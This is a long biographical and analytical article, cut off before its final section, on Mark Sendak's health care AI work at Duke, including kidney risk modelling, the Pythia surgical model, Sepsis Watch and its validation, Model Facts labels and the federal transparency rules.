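# Mark Sendak: a career in health care AI, from Duke to Vega Health

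## Training and early projects at Duke, to 2018

Mark Sendak is a medical graduate who builds artificial intelligence (AI) tools for hospitals. He is co-founder and chief executive of Vega Health, which started in October 2025 and helps health systems choose, install and monitor these tools. Before that, he was Population Health and Data Science Lead at the Duke Institute for Health Innovation (DIHI), part of Duke University's health system in Durham, North Carolina. He also co-leads the Health AI Partnership, a collaborative of health care organizations that he helped launch in 2021. His profile on the website of ONC, the US government's office for health information technology, may confuse readers because it lists his Vega Health title at the top but describes his Duke job in the present tense underneath.

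Sendak earned a bachelor's degree in mathematics at the University of California, Los Angeles, where he won the Charles E. Young Humanitarian Award, the top honor for community service. He then earned an MD and a master's in public policy at Duke, according to his speaker biography for PMWC, a precision medicine conference. In his *Written Testimony* (2024) to the US Senate Finance Committee, he placed mathematics and health policy before the completion of his medical training. His biographies do not date the degrees, but in May 2025 he told Bobby Guelich, in *Closing the Digital Divide with Mark Sendak* (2025), that he had been at Duke for 15 years, at first as a medical student, which puts his arrival around 2010. The PMWC biography lists nearly 11 years leading technical teams there, so that work probably began in 2014 or 2015. He also studied machine learning at Duke alongside Lance Co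 Ting Keh, who co-founded Vega Health with him about a decade later, according to *Meet the co-founder of Vega Health* (Cowan and Co Ting Keh, 2026).

### The Duke Institute for Health Innovation

Duke set up DIHI in 2013 because its earlier efforts at innovation had stayed inside separate departments. *Accelerating health system innovation* (Sandhu, Sendak and colleagues, 2023) describes how the institute works. DIHI's budget grew from about $880,000 in the first year to about $3 million, and it had 11 full-time staff. Each year health system executives name four or five priorities, and frontline staff and trainees propose projects that fit them. DIHI staff, clinical leaders and software engineers review the proposals, twenty finalists pitch in person, and executives and clinical leaders choose ten. Each winning team gets $25,000 to $75,000 and has twelve months to build and pilot its idea.

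That is not much money for hospital software, and it rarely covers the time of the doctors and nurses involved. Teams mainly get help from DIHI staff. A DIHI project manager joins each team, interviews the staff who would use the tool, maps how they work now, and answers to the health system's leadership for the result. Every team also needs the signature of someone who controls resources, such as a hospital president or a division chief, who is expected to clear obstacles during the pilot and find the money to keep the tool going afterwards. Between 2013 and 2021, staff submitted more than 600 proposals, and DIHI supported more than 85 projects, some of which came through other partnerships.

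A tool can go unused even when it has a senior sponsor. In one case, the leaders of Duke's intensive care unit asked for a tool to identify lower-risk heart attack patients in the emergency department, so that fewer of them would take up intensive care beds. The emergency physicians overwhelmingly ignored it. They had to enter data by hand, outside their normal routine, and the benefit went to another department. Some told DIHI that they did not need a "tool to tell them how to do their job."

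Sendak led teams of data scientists, clinicians and machine-learning specialists. He also ran DIHI's scholarship for medical students, who spend a full-time year leading the design and introduction of new tools. Sendak, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Learning in Health Care*, counted eight scholars between 2015 and 2017, alongside 42 students of statistics and computer science. They credited the medical students with nine published papers and seven technology products in use at Duke.

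Outside Duke, he helped organize Machine Learning for Healthcare, an annual computer science conference, according to an undated biography from the agency Thermal Speakers. ONC's profile also lists him on the conference's board. He and his Duke colleagues were fairly blunt about the conference's field in their 2019 article, which reviewed 40 papers from three health care issues of the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, two of which were the conference's own proceedings. Clinicians had collaborated on 23 of the papers. Ten used hospital records from a source other than MIMIC, a free database of critical care records that researchers can use without dealing with a hospital. Only seven papers had both a clinical collaborator and locally collected records, and three of those were the Duke group's projects.

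### Finding kidney disease early

An electronic health record (EHR) is the software in which a hospital stores patient data and clinicians document care. Developers can train a machine-learning model on those records by giving an algorithm the data of many past patients, along with what later happened to each one. The algorithm finds patterns that tended to come before a given outcome, and the finished model uses them to turn a new patient's record into a risk score. A tool that shows a clinician this score and leaves them free to act on it or not is a form of clinical decision support.

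Risk scores are especially useful in population health, the management of care for a whole group of patients, including those who have not made an appointment. Chronic kidney disease is a good example because it usually causes no symptoms until its late stages. Duke was accountable for the cost and quality of care of about 45,000 people on Medicare, the federal insurance program that mainly covers people over 65. Its clinicians kept finding advanced kidney disease too late to do much about it. *Population Health Management Program Helps Improve Kidney Care*, published by Duke Health, names the nephrologist Blake Cameron and the medical director Eugenie Komives as the leaders of the response. DIHI contributed seed money and data expertise. *Predictive modeling improves care, cuts costs for kidney patients*, in the trade publication Health Data Management, lists Sendak as one of four partners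 in the work.

The team began by ranking all the Medicare patients by their risk of kidney failure, using measurements already in the EHR. About 12,000 had kidney disease of at least moderate severity, and nearly 2,000 of those were close to kidney failure and dialysis. DIHI's director, Suresh Balu, reports in *Duke Health AI Journey* (2024) that the first cut reduced 46,143 patients to 1,875. Of these, 1,068 had already seen a nephrologist, 246 had died, 83 turned out not to have chronic kidney disease, and 65 already had kidney failure. That left 413 people for the team to review. The other 78 percent needed no review, but someone had to identify them before the list was useful. (Health Data Management gives 1,100 high-risk patients instead of 1,875 but arrives at the same 413; Balu's breakdown adds up exactly.)

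In June 2015, a nephrologist, a pharmacist and a care manager began meeting weekly. They used a web tool to review each patient's lab trends and medications, and decided within a few minutes what should happen next. Most often they referred the patient to a nephrologist. In milder cases they sent advice to the patient's primary care doctor, and in some severe cases they sped up the transplant process. DIHI calls this "population rounding," after the rounds doctors make on a hospital ward.

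Balu told Health Data Management that the team had found people whom it would otherwise have missed, which is easy to believe. Balu also said that early referral could put off dialysis "by years," but supporting that claim would require a comparison with similar patients whom the team did not review, and the article doesn't include one. Duke was satisfied enough to extend the method to fatty liver disease, peripheral artery disease and palliative care. Balu's slides also quote an unnamed technical colleague who thought that differences in algorithm performance were negligible compared with the difference a good physician champion makes.

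### The cost of doing it again

Sendak also used the kidney project to study the cost of adopting such tools. In *Barriers to Achieving Economies of Scale in Analysis of EHR Data*, Sendak, Balu and Schulman (2017) put the cost of validating the kidney tool and fitting it into clinical work at $217,138. (The 2019 article rounds this to $220,000 and describes it as covering development too.) They estimated that bringing the same application to every multihospital system in the country would cost $38.8 million, about 179 times what Duke had spent, because each system would have to repeat development and validation that Duke had already done.

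Sendak and colleagues blamed the state of EHR technology. Under a 2009 law, the federal government had spent $28 billion to get hospitals to adopt EHRs, yet the systems hospitals bought did not let them use their data quickly for programs like this one. The $38.8 million is a much smaller sum, but it pays for only one tool for one disease, and hospitals would face a similar bill for the next one. The figure is also projected from one institution's experience, so it is better read as an indication of scale than as a budget.

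Most of the money goes to work other than inventing a formula. Balu's slides show that the kidney tool drew on risk measures that other researchers had published in 2011 and 2014. Much of the work is preparing the data. Sandhu and colleagues report that creatinine, a standard blood test of kidney function, appeared in Duke's EHR under 14 names, and the team had to find and group them all before any formula could use the results. A second hospital would have its own names for creatinine and everything else in the model.

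A model that works at one hospital may also be inaccurate at another. In the 2019 article, Sendak and colleagues point to a model for *Clostridium difficile*, a gut infection that patients often catch in hospital, which other researchers had tested at two academic medical centers. Some of the top risk factors at one center were protective at the other. Hospitals differ in how they treat patients and record care, and a model trained at one hospital reflects its practices. So the buyer has to test the model on local patients, and perhaps retrain it. The work continues after that, because a new blood analyzer or a new drug entry in the EHR can change the data and cause errors in a model that worked the month before.

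In *Machine Learning in Healthcare*, a version of the article that DIHI published itself, Sendak, Gao and colleagues cite Kaiser Permanente, the country's largest integrated health system, to show that none of this is inevitable. When Kaiser launched its EHR in 2003, it required all its regions to organize their data in the same way, and new tools could then spread quickly between them. Most of American health care had instead let each hospital customize how it organized its data.

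### Pythia

DIHI chose to clean its data once and reuse the result. That effort produced Pythia, a database of surgical records updated largely by software. Corey, Kashyap and colleagues used it in *Development and validation of machine learning models to identify high-risk surgical patients* (2018) to predict which patients would have complications after an operation. Sendak was the last author, where medical papers usually list the senior researcher. The aim was to find patients who should go to a special clinic, where staff could improve their health before surgery.

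The team drew on 37 million patient encounters at Duke. After excluding operations with missing data, they had 99,755 procedures on 66,370 adults between January 2014 and January 2017. Each procedure had 194 features, including age, sex, other illnesses, medications and the type of operation. The models predicted 14 outcomes within 30 days, including death and a catch-all category of "any complication." Complications followed 16 percent of the operations, and death 0.5 percent. The team trained the models on the earlier 88,255 procedures and tested them on the latest 11,500. This is a stricter test than a random split because it mimics using the model on future Duke patients.

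They compared random forests, boosted trees and the lasso. The first two combine the results of many decision trees. The lasso is a form of logistic regression that gives each feature x<sub>j</sub> a weight β<sub>j</sub>, so that the log-odds of a complication are β<sub>0</sub> + Σβ<sub>j</sub>x<sub>j</sub>. The weights minimize the prediction error plus a penalty, λΣ|β<sub>j</sub>|. The penalty makes the weights of unhelpful features exactly zero, which leaves a shorter list that a clinician can read.

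Such models are usually judged by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen patient who had the complication scored higher than a randomly chosen patient who did not. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. For predicting whether a patient would have any complication, the lasso reached 0.836, boosted trees 0.835 and random forests 0.829. The scores were so close that the team picked the lasso because its weights let doctors see what was driving a patient's risk. They built an online calculator around it with nine input fields.

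The calculator marks a patient as high risk above a threshold of roughly 14 percent. At that setting it caught 77.5 percent of the patients who went on to have a complication, and 36 percent of the patients it flagged actually had one. *Better medicine through machine learning*, a 2018 editorial in *PLOS Medicine*, gives this as about one in three. A false alarm led only to an extra assessment before surgery, and Duke's clinicians thought they could handle the roughly 35 percent of patients they would be sent.

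Corey and colleagues also ran two comparisons, and one is much stronger than the other. The good one set the model against the rules of thumb that Duke's experts used to refer older patients, such as taking more than five medications. Among 5,734 patients over 65, the expert rules picked out 3,102 people and the model only 1,933. From the percentages in the paper, about 697 of the experts' group had complications, against about 733 of the model's. The model found slightly more of the patients in trouble while flagging over a thousand fewer. (The paper puts the complication rate in the experts' group at 16.55 percent, but its other figures imply that this is the rate among all 5,734 patients, and that the experts' group stood at 22.5 percent.)

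The team also compared Pythia with the American College of Surgeons' surgical risk calculator, which is the most widely used in the US and draws on data from 393 institutions. Pythia was better at predicting death, with an AUC of 0.79 against 0.67. However, the test used just 75 patients, all from Duke, and the team had deliberately raised the share who died to 16 percent, or twelve patients. Pythia identified eleven of those deaths and the national calculator nine, so the difference in sensitivity rests on two patients. Corey and colleagues call for larger samples.

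The study had other limitations. The team dropped almost a third of the operations in the original data, mostly because the medication list was missing, and patients with incomplete records may well differ from the rest. The model also used the number of procedure codes that staff recorded during the operation, which a clinic can only estimate in advance. Because the study was retrospective, it measured how well the model predicted complications, not whether using it prevented any. At publication, the team was still planning to connect the calculator to Duke's EHR and to retrain it every year.

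Corey and colleagues argued that their results favored local data, because a national model averages over hospitals that differ too much. Later work at DIHI also supported using local data. Sandhu and colleagues mention an experiment, also on surgical complications, in which a hospital sometimes got a more accurate model from its own records than from the pooled records of several hospitals. This favors places like Duke, which has the engineers to build its own models, but a hospital without them may have to pay to build the most accurate model itself.

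## Sepsis Watch: building a hospital AI system and testing it, 2016 to 2025

Sendak is best known for Sepsis Watch, software that Duke uses to find emergency patients with sepsis and keep their treatment on schedule. Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. In *The Effect of Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock Management Bundle (SEP-1) Compliance*, Ford, Morrison and colleagues (2025) report that the US has more than 1.7 million sepsis cases and 350,000 sepsis deaths a year.

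Doctors want to treat sepsis early, but it is hard to recognize. It has many causes, and its early signs, such as a fever or a fast pulse, are common in other illnesses. Sepsis also has no agreed definition, as Bedoya, Futoma and colleagues (2020) point out in *Machine learning for early detection of sepsis*, so Duke had to choose one before it could train a model. It counted patients as septic once they had at least two signs of inflammation throughout the body (such as an abnormal temperature or a heart rate above 90), evidence of organ damage, and an order for a blood culture, a test for microbes in the blood. Doctors usually order that test because they already suspect an infection, so Duke's definition depends partly on their judgment.

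### Why the earlier alerts failed

Duke already had an alert for deteriorating patients in Epic, its EHR. It used the National Early Warning Score, which adds up points for abnormal vital signs. The score takes only the latest reading of each sign, so it misses trends, and its purpose is to flag anyone at risk of cardiac arrest, intensive care or death, whatever the cause. According to HIMSS's *Squeaky Clean Data Strategy That Prevents Sepsis*, a 2023 promotional case study from a health technology association, the alert went off 447 times a day for an average of 42 patients, and only 6.8 percent of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Many of the worst false alarms came from very fit people with naturally low blood pressure. (HIMSS puts the share of false alerts at 63 percent in one place and at 5.5 false alerts for each true one, or 85 percent, in another, so its figures are approximate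 at best.)

Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues (2020) write in *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* that Duke's earlier alerts did not improve outcomes and caused significant alarm fatigue, in which staff stop responding because so many alarms are false. Duke's patients also often got only some of the SEP-1 bundle, and staff often missed the follow-up items due at three and six hours. Medicare measures US hospitals on this bundle, a set of timed tests and treatments for sepsis that includes blood cultures, antibiotics, fluids and a blood test for lactate.

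Frontline clinicians proposed a new system in October 2015, and work began in April 2016. Cara O'Brien, a physician in Duke's Department of Medicine, led the clinical side. She was later principal investigator of the trial, and Sendak was its study director. Balu ran DIHI, and the statisticians Joseph Futoma and Katherine Heller helped develop the model. The team started with the emergency department because 68 percent of Duke's sepsis cases appeared within 24 hours of a patient's arrival there.

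### From the patient's record to a phone call

In late 2018, Sepsis Watch monitored patients in Duke University Hospital's emergency department. Every five minutes, it pulled new data from the EHR and checked whether each patient met Duke's criteria for sepsis. Every hour, the model recalculated the risk that each patient would soon meet them. A tablet showed each patient as a colored card: black for patients who met the criteria, red for high risk, orange for medium and yellow for low.

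A rapid response nurse carried the tablet. These nurses normally go to patients anywhere in the hospital who suddenly get worse, and they covered Sepsis Watch remotely alongside that work. When a black or red card appeared, the nurse read the patient's chart and phoned the emergency physician, who decided whether to treat the patient for sepsis. If the physician decided to treat, the nurse moved the card to a treatment page that tracked each item of the bundle, and called again if an item was missing. If the physician decided not to, the nurse either kept monitoring the patient or marked the case as screened.

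The team chose these nurses because emergency staff were already tired of alerts. It changed the routine as problems came up. At first the nurses relayed reminders through a charge nurse, so the team had them call the bedside nurse directly. The first version of the software also let users hide a patient for 12 hours, but a version released in January 2019 kept every patient visible.

The physician's role also affected the system's legal status. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can regulate software that diagnoses disease as a medical device. Sendak and colleagues worked with regulatory officials, whose agency they do not name, to make sure that Sepsis Watch qualified as clinical decision support instead. The model only prompted clinicians to look more closely, and an attending physician had to confirm each case before the nurse moved it to the treatment page. Duke also stated in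 its trial registration that the study did not involve an FDA-regulated device. That was Duke's position around the 2018 launch, and the FDA might classify the same software differently today.

### How the model works

Hospital data arrive at irregular times. A nurse may record a patient's pulse every hour, while the lab measures creatinine once a day. The original model handled this in two stages. The first was a Gaussian process, a statistical method that treats each vital sign or lab value as a curve over time, with only a few points recorded. It estimates the rest of the curve and the uncertainty of each estimate, which grows with distance from a real reading.

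Duke's version estimated all the curves together, so a change in one measurement could inform the estimate of another. In a common form of the method, the covariance between measurement i at time t and measurement j at time s is K<sub>ij</sub> × k(t, s). K<sub>ij</sub> describes how closely the two measurements move together, and k(t, s) usually shrinks as t and s get further apart.

The second stage was a recurrent neural network, a model that reads a sequence one step at a time. Each hour, it combined its summary of the earlier data, h<sub>t−1</sub>, with the new data, x<sub>t</sub>, to make an updated summary, h<sub>t</sub> = g(h<sub>t−1</sub>, x<sub>t</sub>), and turned h<sub>t</sub> into a risk between 0 and 1. The inputs included the hourly estimates from the Gaussian process, markers showing which measurements were missing, and fixed facts such as age and earlier illnesses. The network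 learned to predict whether a patient would meet the sepsis criteria within four hours.

Bedoya and colleagues developed and tested the deep-learning model on 42,979 Duke admissions from October 2014 to December 2015, of which 19 percent involved sepsis. They set each method to raise an average of three alarms an hour and counted how many of the 17.9 daily sepsis cases it found early. The deep-learning model found 10.5, a random forest found 10.1, and the National Early Warning Score found 3.03. Most of the gain over the simple score therefore came from using machine learning, and deep learning added only 0.4 cases a day over the random forest. The deep-learning model gave a median warning of five hours.

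The first live version left out the Gaussian process. Sendak and colleagues write that this reduced performance only minimally and saved engineering effort. It was probably a sensible trade-off, but Bedoya and colleagues therefore report results for a somewhat different model from the one the nurses first used.

Unlike the Pythia team, Duke's clinical leaders accepted a model whose scores came without explanations. They reasoned that sepsis has many causes but the treatment is largely the same, so a doctor gains less from knowing why the score is high.

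### Launch and trust

Before the launch, Duke ran the system silently on live data for three months. Clinical leaders reviewed 50 high-risk cases to check the alarm threshold, and the team agreed that a single nurse should get no more than four high-risk alerts an hour. The actual load was much lower, averaging about 14 patients a day who met the sepsis criteria and another seven at high risk.

Sepsis Watch went live at noon on November 5, 2018, with a nurse who had helped design it as the first user. Over the six-month pilot it was available 99.34 percent of the time, or roughly 29 hours of downtime. Sendak and colleagues estimate that the project took about 8,000 hours of staff time, equal to four people working full-time for a year. That estimate excludes students and trainees, but it is still far more than the $220,000 kidney model needed.

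*Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*, a 2024 preprint by Valan, Prakash and colleagues with Sendak as last author, calls Sepsis Watch the first deep-learning model in routine clinical care in the United States. Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues at the University of California San Diego make a narrower claim in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (2024). They write that Sepsis Watch was the only deep-learning sepsis model that they knew of to be tested in an emergency department before their own. HIMSS is wrong to call it the world's first machine-learning model for sepsis screening, because another group had already published a small randomized trial of such a model in 2017.

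Rapid response nurses would soon be phoning emergency physicians about their patients, though the two groups had rarely dealt with each other. In the last four weeks before the launch, the team spent nearly a dozen hours a week bringing them together. Clinicians did the promotion, while the statisticians and developers stayed mostly out of sight. The team showed statistics to hospital leaders and individual patient cases to frontline staff. It called Sepsis Watch a "tool" and never used the term "artificial intelligence" in communications or presentations. This was partly to avoid seeming to tell clinicians how to do their jobs, the complaint that had caused the heart attack tool to fail. Duke Health's later *Duke's Augmented Intelligence System Helps Prevent Sepsis in the ED* uses the abbreviation AI, but for "augmented intelligence."

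For *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* (2020), Sandhu, Lin and colleagues interviewed eight of the nurses and seven emergency physicians between January and April 2019. The nurses trusted the system and overwhelmingly preferred it to the earlier score. The physicians were less enthusiastic. One reported that at least two patients had gone to intensive care without a call from Sepsis Watch, and another said that "every single call we get is completely disruptive to workflow." Several thought it would be more useful to trainees or to hospitals with less experience of sepsis, though some said it had made them more vigilant.

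One physician complained of getting a phone call within an hour of every blood culture order. This is a fair criticism of the design, because the order is part of Duke's definition of sepsis. A patient who already has the other signs meets the definition as soon as the doctor orders the test, so the nurse calls about possible sepsis when the doctor is already considering it.

The interviewees were volunteers at one hospital, and four of the 15 had helped develop the system, so the interviews may overstate how much staff liked it. Both groups also told Sandhu and colleagues that they knew too little about the model to judge whether it was valid. They relied on their own experience with it, and several physicians asked for feedback on cases they had missed but Sepsis Watch had found.

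### Whether patients did better

Duke reports large improvements in sepsis care. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation states that Duke has doubled its compliance with the three-hour part of the SEP-1 bundle since the launch. The institute's *Sepsis Watch* bases this claim on a comparison of Medicare's figures for the pilot with the average for the two years before it. HIMSS reports that compliance at Duke University Hospital rose from 31 to 68 percent, and that sepsis mortality across Duke's three hospitals fell from 8 to 5.5 percent. The institute's *Intrapreneurs 2025* (2025) gives different measures, an 89 percent increase in compliance and a 27 percent fall in deaths relative to the number expected.

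The size of the improvement depends on how Duke measures compliance. Sendak and colleagues reported that in the six months before September 2018, 51 percent of the patients who developed sepsis in the emergency department got antibiotics, a lactate test and a blood culture within three hours. Since compliance cannot double from 51 percent, the doubling presumably reflects Medicare's way of selecting and scoring cases, which gave Duke a lower starting point.

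HIMSS produced the case study to promote its own scheme for rating hospitals' EHRs. The case study gives no patient numbers or dates for the fall in mortality from 8 to 5.5 percent. It cites no study, and Duke does not appear to have published one with those figures.

Even with full data, a before-and-after comparison could not show that the model saved lives, because Duke changed several things at once. It trained nurses in sepsis care, assigned one to follow up on each case, and sent staff weekly reports on compliance. Medicare was also moving toward publishing hospitals' SEP-1 scores, which gave Duke another reason to improve. Some or all of the gain might have happened with a simpler alert. Hospitals also tend to start such projects when their figures are unusually bad, and these often improve on their own.

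Better detection can also lower the death rate by changing who counts as a sepsis patient. Imagine a hospital with 1,000 sepsis patients, of whom 80 die, a rate of 8 percent. If it starts to recognize another 455 mild cases, and all of those patients survive, the rate falls to 5.5 percent with the same 80 deaths. (These numbers are invented, and nothing shows that this happened at Duke. A fixed definition of sepsis would reduce the problem, but HIMSS does not give the one behind its figures.)

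Duke registered a trial, NCT03655626. *Implementation and Evaluations of Sepsis Watch* lists 32,003 emergency patients in a single group, all of whom got Sepsis Watch, and a completion date of July 5, 2019. The main outcome was completion of the bundle. Mortality was a secondary outcome, and the team also planned to track antibiotic use, since a sepsis alarm can lead doctors to treat people who do not need it. A copy of the registry entry, last updated on July 31, 2019, shows no results. Boussina and colleagues wrote in January 2024 that nobody had yet reported patient outcomes for Sepsis Watch, and Duke does not appear to have published the trial's results since.

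Sendak and colleagues did not randomize patients because the same few nurses would have cared for both groups and would have struggled to ignore what they had learned from the software. The team suggested that a later trial could randomize whole hospitals or units instead. Such a trial would be much more convincing, but Duke had only three hospitals and would have needed partners to run a large one.

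It is unclear whether completing the bundle saves lives, so higher compliance is limited evidence of benefit. Ford and colleagues reviewed 17 studies of this question, none of them randomized and none with a low risk of bias. Twelve compared patients who got the full bundle with patients who did not, and five of those found a survival benefit in at least one group. The other five studies compared mortality before and after hospitals adopted SEP-1. Only one found a benefit, and it did not account for the existing trend in deaths. Ford and colleagues concluded that there was no moderate- or high-level evidence linking SEP-1 to survival.

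In one study in the review, which covered 6,404 patients at four hospitals, 16.6 percent of those who got the full bundle died, against 19.5 percent of the rest. After the researchers adjusted for differences between the two groups, the gap shrank to 0.1 percentage points. Prompt treatment may still help many people with sepsis, but a hospital can't assume that a better SEP-1 score means fewer deaths.

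The strongest evidence for a comparable system comes from San Diego, where Boussina and colleagues studied 6,217 sepsis patients before and after the launch of a deep-learning model called COMPOSER. After the launch, mortality was 1.9 percentage points lower than expected from earlier trends. The study was not randomized.

### Testing the model in Ohio

Sepsis Watch has better evidence on whether its model works outside Duke. In *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (2025), Valan, Prakash and colleagues tested the model on records of 205,005 visits in 2020 and 2021 to the four emergency departments of Summa Health, a community health system in Ohio. External validation means testing a model on patients from an organization other than the one where it was built.

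They used two measures of accuracy. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (the same measure as Pythia's AUC), shows how well a model ranks patients by risk. It ranged from 0.906 to 0.960 across the four sites, which is very good. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, ranged from only 0.177 to 0.252. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of sepsis cases detected. Lowering the alarm threshold usually raises recall and reduces precision. AUPRC is roughly the average precision over all levels of recall. A perfect model scores 1, and random guessing scores about the share of patients who have the condition, which was 0.034 (3.4 percent) at Summa.

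The two measures can differ so much because sepsis is rare. In a hypothetical emergency department with 10,000 patients, 2 percent of them with sepsis, 200 have sepsis and 9,800 do not. A model with 80 percent sensitivity finds 160 of the 200. If its specificity is 95 percent, it also raises false alarms for 5 percent of the others, or 490 people. The staff get 650 alarms, and about three out of four are false. If 20 percent of the patients had sepsis, the same model would raise 1,600 true alarms and 400 false ones.

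Of Summa's four sites, Green, a standalone emergency department, had the smallest share of sepsis cases, about 1 percent. The model had its highest AUROC there but its lowest AUPRC. At most settings, a nurse at Green would see the largest share of false alarms, even though a hospital that looked only at the AUROC might expect the model to work best there.

The 2024 preprint shows how many alerts staff would get at Summa's busiest site, Akron City Hospital. At one threshold, the model would find 84 percent of sepsis cases an average of 4.2 hours early, with 29 alerts a day, about one in five of them correct. At a much lower threshold, it would find nearly every case, but with 147 alerts a day, only 2 percent of them correct. (Elsewhere the preprint gives seven alerts a day at 20 percent precision. That would be too few to find the reported share of cases, so 29 is more believable.) One correct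 alert in five may be acceptable if a nurse can check a chart quickly, and it is a better rate than that of Duke's old alert.

In June 2024, Duke launched an updated version, Sepsis Watch 2.0, at Duke Regional Hospital. In the first 60 days, the system sent pages about 376 emergency patients, 131 of whom (35 percent) had a diagnosis in the septicemia category. That percentage is not directly comparable with the Ohio figure, because the pages covered patients who already met the sepsis criteria as well as those at high risk, and hospitals' diagnosis codes miss many sepsis cases.

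The Ohio study is good evidence that the model can rank patients by risk in a different hospital system. The model performed about equally well for Black and white patients at the main site, but the smallest site had only 279 visits by Black patients, too few to say much. Valan and colleagues also attached a Model Facts label, a one-page summary of the tool for clinicians. However, most of the evaluators came from Duke, and the study used Duke's own definition of sepsis, which includes a blood culture order. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested another model on 198,494 patient encounters and found that its performance varied substantially with the definition they used.

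The study was also retrospective, so no nurse at Summa made a call because of it. Nor did the study compare Sepsis Watch with the sepsis model that Epic sells. Valan and colleagues recommend that a hospital first run the model silently and set the threshold to suit the number of alerts its staff can handle. Few hospitals outside Duke have had reason to do this, because an attempt to sell Sepsis Watch elsewhere failed.

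## AI labels, the Health AI Partnership and advice to government, 2020 to 2025

Sepsis Watch's first users felt they knew too little about the model to judge it. *Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users* (Sendak, Gao and colleagues, 2020) proposed a one-page Model Facts label to tell clinicians more. The label is laid out like a food or drug label and covers what the model does, how well it works and when not to use it.

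The idea came from another Duke model, which estimated at admission how likely a patient was to die in the hospital. The team wanted doctors to use it to talk sooner with high-risk patients about their goals and palliative care. During planning, someone asked whether the model could also help decide who should go to intensive care.

Withholding care from patients because a model gives them a low risk of death would be dangerous. The model learns from patients whom the hospital has already treated, so a low score may mean only that treatment usually works. In 2015, Microsoft researchers described this problem in a pneumonia model that rated patients with asthma as less likely to die, because hospitals sent them to intensive care, where they did well. A doctor who relied on that score might have sent them home. Duke's study of its own mortality model, *Prospective and External Evaluation of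 a Machine Learning Model*, includes an early version of the label, which warns against using the model to prioritize patients for intensive care or to limit anyone's care.

### What goes on the label

The example label in the 2020 paper is for a sepsis model. It lists the model's name, version and locale, the place where it is in use, at the top. A hospital that adopts the model has to write a new label with results from its own patients, so that its doctors don't rely on accuracy figures from somewhere else. Sendak and colleagues compare this to the local data on drug resistance that doctors use to choose an antibiotic. The version number helps doctors avoid relying on an outdated label, because an updated model may perform differently.

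A summary of the model and an explanation of how it calculates the risk score come next. They help clinicians understand which risk the score measures. Without them, a doctor could easily mistake a high sepsis score for a sign of severe illness in general, or a low one for a sign that the patient is fine.

The section on validation and performance should keep clinicians from trusting a model because of one impressive statistic. Sendak and colleagues write that the AUC "provides no actionable guidance" to someone who has just received an alert, partly because it doesn't depend on how common the condition is, a problem the Ohio test of Sepsis Watch later illustrated. The sepsis label therefore also includes the positive predictive value, or precision. This section and a final one for other information link to published studies.

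The two remaining sections, "uses and directions" and "warnings," cover matters that papers on machine-learning models rarely discuss. The sepsis label has four main warnings:

- Use the model only in settings where someone has evaluated it.
- Do not use it after a patient's first episode of sepsis.
- Do not use it in an intensive care unit without further evaluation.
- Do not let it assign treatment automatically.

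The second warning makes sense because a model that predicts the start of sepsis is of little use once the patient has it. The third is probably there because intensive care patients are already so sick that signs that would stand out in an emergency department are routine.

Sendak and colleagues presented the label as a draft that needed rigorous testing before adoption. They noted that researchers had tested "Drug Facts" boxes, a similar summary for medicines, in several randomized trials, but that they had no such evidence for their label. They also left open how to reach clinicians who may not realize a model is involved, such as someone who gets a text message. Duke's emergency physicians had a similar problem, because Sepsis Watch reached them through a phone call from a nurse.

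Sandhu and colleagues report that DIHI went on to make the labels for its machine-learning projects. Later research supports keeping them short. In *Understanding Clinicians' Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*, a 2026 interview study, participants said that clinicians may ignore or misunderstand even essential information if it is hard to find or badly organized. They preferred to have the information inside the software. However, interviews can't show whether a label changes what doctors do.

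### The federal transparency rule

In February 2024, Sendak told the Senate Finance Committee that Duke's labels "laid the groundwork" for ONC's rule on algorithm transparency. ONC had finalized that rule, HTI-1, two months earlier. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) calls it the first federal transparency requirement for predictive AI in certified EHRs.

From January 2025, certified software that offered a predictive tool had to give users 31 "source attributes." Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists the tool's intended use, known risks, training data, validation and performance among them. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) adds "out of scope use," which is very close to the label's warnings. The rule also went further than the label by requiring developers to disclose who paid for the tool and how they would maintain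 it.

The content of Duke's label and ONC's rule clearly overlaps, but that doesn't prove that ONC built on Duke's work. Some of the attributes, such as the developer and the funding source, came from ONC's existing requirements for older kinds of decision support. Researchers outside health care proposed "model cards" for AI models in 2019, which Sendak and colleagues cite, and ONC now uses the same term for its own requirement. Duke's label was an early example in medicine and may well have influenced the rule, but "laid the groundwork" is Sendak's description of his own team's work.

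Duke's label is one page for a clinician, with results from the hospital where that clinician works. The rule, by contrast, applied to developers of certified health software, and only if they chose to include predictive tools, as the law firm Mintz explains in *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). A hospital could receive all 31 attributes and still not know how well the tool worked on its own patients.

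In December 2025, ONC proposed to "fully remove" the requirement as part of *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, a deregulatory proposal known as HTI-5. According to the law firm Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*, ONC's reasons were a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's wish to deregulate AI. In a letter to ONC about the plan, the California Attorney General (2026) compared the disclosures to a nutrition label.

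ONC issued the final rule on October 26, 2026. Landi (2026), in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*, describes it as much narrower than the proposal. It still eliminated the AI model cards, according to Pennic (2026) in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*. Most of the rule takes effect on December 27, 2026, and the rest on January 1, 2027, so in early December 2026 the model card requirement remains in force for a few more weeks.

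ONC's point about the lack of evidence is fair. Sendak and colleagues had called for testing in 2020, but he cited no tests in his testimony four years later. However, the requirement had been in force for less than a year when ONC proposed to drop it, which left little time to find out whether it was useful.

### The Health AI Partnership

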